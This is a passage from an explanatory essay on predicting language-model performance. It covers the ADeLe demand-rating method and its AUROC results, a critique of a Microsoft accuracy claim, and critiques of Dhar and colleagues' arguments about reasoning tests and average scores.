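A statistical method could avoid some of these mistakes by using a model's own record instead of human expectations. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed one called ADeLe in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026. It works as follows:

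1. Write a scale for each of 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three examples for every level.
2. Have a language model rate many questions on these scales. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.
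3. Give all the questions to the model being studied and mark its answers.
4. For each ability, work out how often the model succeeds at each level, leaving out questions that make a higher demand of some other kind. Then fit a smooth curve to these results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.
5. Train a simple program, called an assessor, to estimate the model's chance of success from the 19 ratings.
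6. Rate a new question in the same way, and give the ratings to the assessor.

A classic test of social understanding illustrates the ratings. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The task might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. Suppose its chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty *d* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − 4.3)), with the steepness of the curve invented for this example. The model would then answer 79% of questions correctly at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

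Suppose the same model has abilities of 3.5 in logic and 2.5 in spatial reasoning (both invented). It should be able to answer a chemistry question that demands level 3 in science, 2 in logic and 0 in spatial reasoning. It will probably fail a question that makes the same demands in science and logic but also involves imagining a molecule from behind, which requires level 4 spatial reasoning. Comparing the model's abilities with the question's demands also identifies spatial reasoning as the likely reason for the failure, so someone could try describing the molecule's shape in words.

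An ability measured in this way depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of roughly 3,800 science questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its measured ability at 4.3. Measured ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas a general factor can change when researchers add models to the sample.

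### What the ratings revealed about benchmarks

The ratings also help explain why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its scores predict. In a blog post, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with what they did measure. They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability only if its questions covered a suitable range of demands on that ability. By that standard, nine of the 14 measured none of the abilities their designers had claimed. SciBench, a set of university science problems, did best, with a 40% overlap between claimed and measured abilities. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of knowledge, so someone who reasons well might still fail it.

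Researchers who disagree about whether language models can reason may therefore have been using tests of different difficulty. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes both sides as partly right for this reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Someone who knew only the first score, and that the second test also measured reasoning, would have predicted the second score very badly.

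### How accurate the predictions were

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models and compared it with two other assessors. One was a Llama model trained to predict success directly from the text of a question. The other used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

They measured accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using a model's average score as the prediction, because every question then gets the same probability.

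| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

(These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.)

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted success no better than a language model trained on the text, but they needed about four seconds of computing instead of 300 hours. The ratings did better by comparison as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the topics or phrases they had linked to success meant something different in the new questions.

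The probabilities based on the ratings were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model and 11 for the embeddings. This accuracy matters to someone who wants to use a model only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

However, the ratings helped least with the strongest model. On new benchmarks, predictions based on the ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.740 for the trained Llama model's predictions. For OpenAI's o1, which answered the most questions correctly, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. The predictions based on ratings still gave much more realistic probabilities for o1, but they were barely better at predicting which questions it would fail.

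Microsoft claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama. The AUROCs were 0.852 and 0.843 on new tasks, and 0.826 and 0.818 on new benchmarks. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, predicting that it would always succeed would be 84% accurate but would identify none of its failures.

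### What the method needs

The assessor learns from a model's results on thousands of varied questions, so it can't predict performance from one impressive success. The new questions must also make demands similar to those of the old ones, though their subjects can differ. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy on new benchmarks to combinations of demands that their 20 benchmarks did not cover.

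The assessor also needs failures to learn from. Few of the questions reached level 5, and the best models answered many of those correctly. The ADeLe Team acknowledge in their blog post that much more powerful models have appeared since they developed the first version in early 2025. Current models would probably fail too few of the original questions for an assessor to learn much about their limits. The team plan to add harder questions and extend the scales to 10.

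The ratings could also become less reliable as questions get harder. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions, but a rater that can't solve a problem may not know what solving it requires.

The first version covers only written questions with answers that can be marked, and includes no tasks involving robots, pictures or long projects. Only about 300 questions tested social understanding, so predictions about it are less certain.

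A good prediction may not need all 19 ratings, since the researchers found that the six most useful ones gave comparably high accuracy. They also say that a good part of what makes success predictable comes from how long, how unusual and how guessable a question is. For example, ten easy additions in one question are no harder than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. A much shorter list may therefore be enough to predict a failure, although the full profile of 18 abilities is useful for explaining it.

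These results also partly support people's intuitions. Models usually had lower success rates on questions that made higher demands, as rated on scales written in terms people can understand. People who expect a model to fail at harder questions are often right, but they need to consider what makes a question hard for that model.

### Do intelligence tests predict practical performance?

If no profile is available, a buyer might rely on a test of general reasoning. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that such tests poorly predict which models people prefer and how well models do practical work.

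Dhar and colleagues present two charts as evidence. One shows models' scores on the puzzle tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 alongside their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The other shows scores on three practical benchmarks, which test answering science questions, picking out names and other details from text, and programming. They observe that a model with a higher ARC score does not necessarily have a higher LMArena rating, and that good results on one practical benchmark don't guarantee good results on another.

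That finding is much weaker than it sounds, because it would also hold for two closely related tests. If scores on two tests follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.8, then in about one pair of models out of five, the model that does better on one test will do worse on the other. A few such pairs on a chart therefore don't show that the tests are unrelated. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the correlation is closer to 0.8 or 0.2.

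The choice of tests could also hide a relationship. In mid-2025 most leading models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, so the differences between them were small and depended partly on luck. Votes on LMArena depend on tone and layout as well as correctness, and a model could get better at reasoning without becoming more popular with people who mostly ask for recipes and emails. Dhar and colleagues may well be right that puzzle scores are a bad way to choose a model for office work, but their charts can't establish how bad they are.

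### What an average score can predict

Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring a model's performance across a broad sample of tasks instead. They offer a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*) when a model is tested on *n* tasks with *m* questions each. This would be true only if the model were equally good at every task, and the mistake makes extra questions look as valuable as extra tasks.

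Suppose a model's true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an evaluator can ask it 2,500 questions. If all the questions come from one task, the score will typically be about 20 points away from the model's average over all tasks. If they come from 25 tasks, with 100 questions each, the typical error is about 4 points. Spreading the questions over many tasks therefore gives a much better estimate of the average, even though the score on each task is less precise.

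But even a user who knew the exact average in this example would typically be wrong by 20 points when using it to predict performance on one new task. The average may be good enough for a company that plans to use a model for hundreds of different small jobs, but a hospital that wants it for one job needs to know how well it will do that job. The demand ratings are an attempt to predict this without first testing the model on the job.

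Nobody appears to have compared people with the demand-based assessor on the same questions. Vafa and colleagues' figure of 81% measures how well BERT predicted changes in people's beliefs, not how well people predicted a model's answers, so it can't be compared with the assessor's 0.810 on new tasks. A fair comparison would show people and the assessor the same record of a model's successes and failures, then have both predict its answers to new questions.

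Researchers would also have to compare people with the assessor on longer work, where no one has yet tested the ratings. The consultants' case about brands combined a spreadsheet, several interviews and a written recommendation, unlike the questions in the first version of ADeLe. Before relying on the model for a new case of that kind, a company can have people try it on similar cases with known answers.
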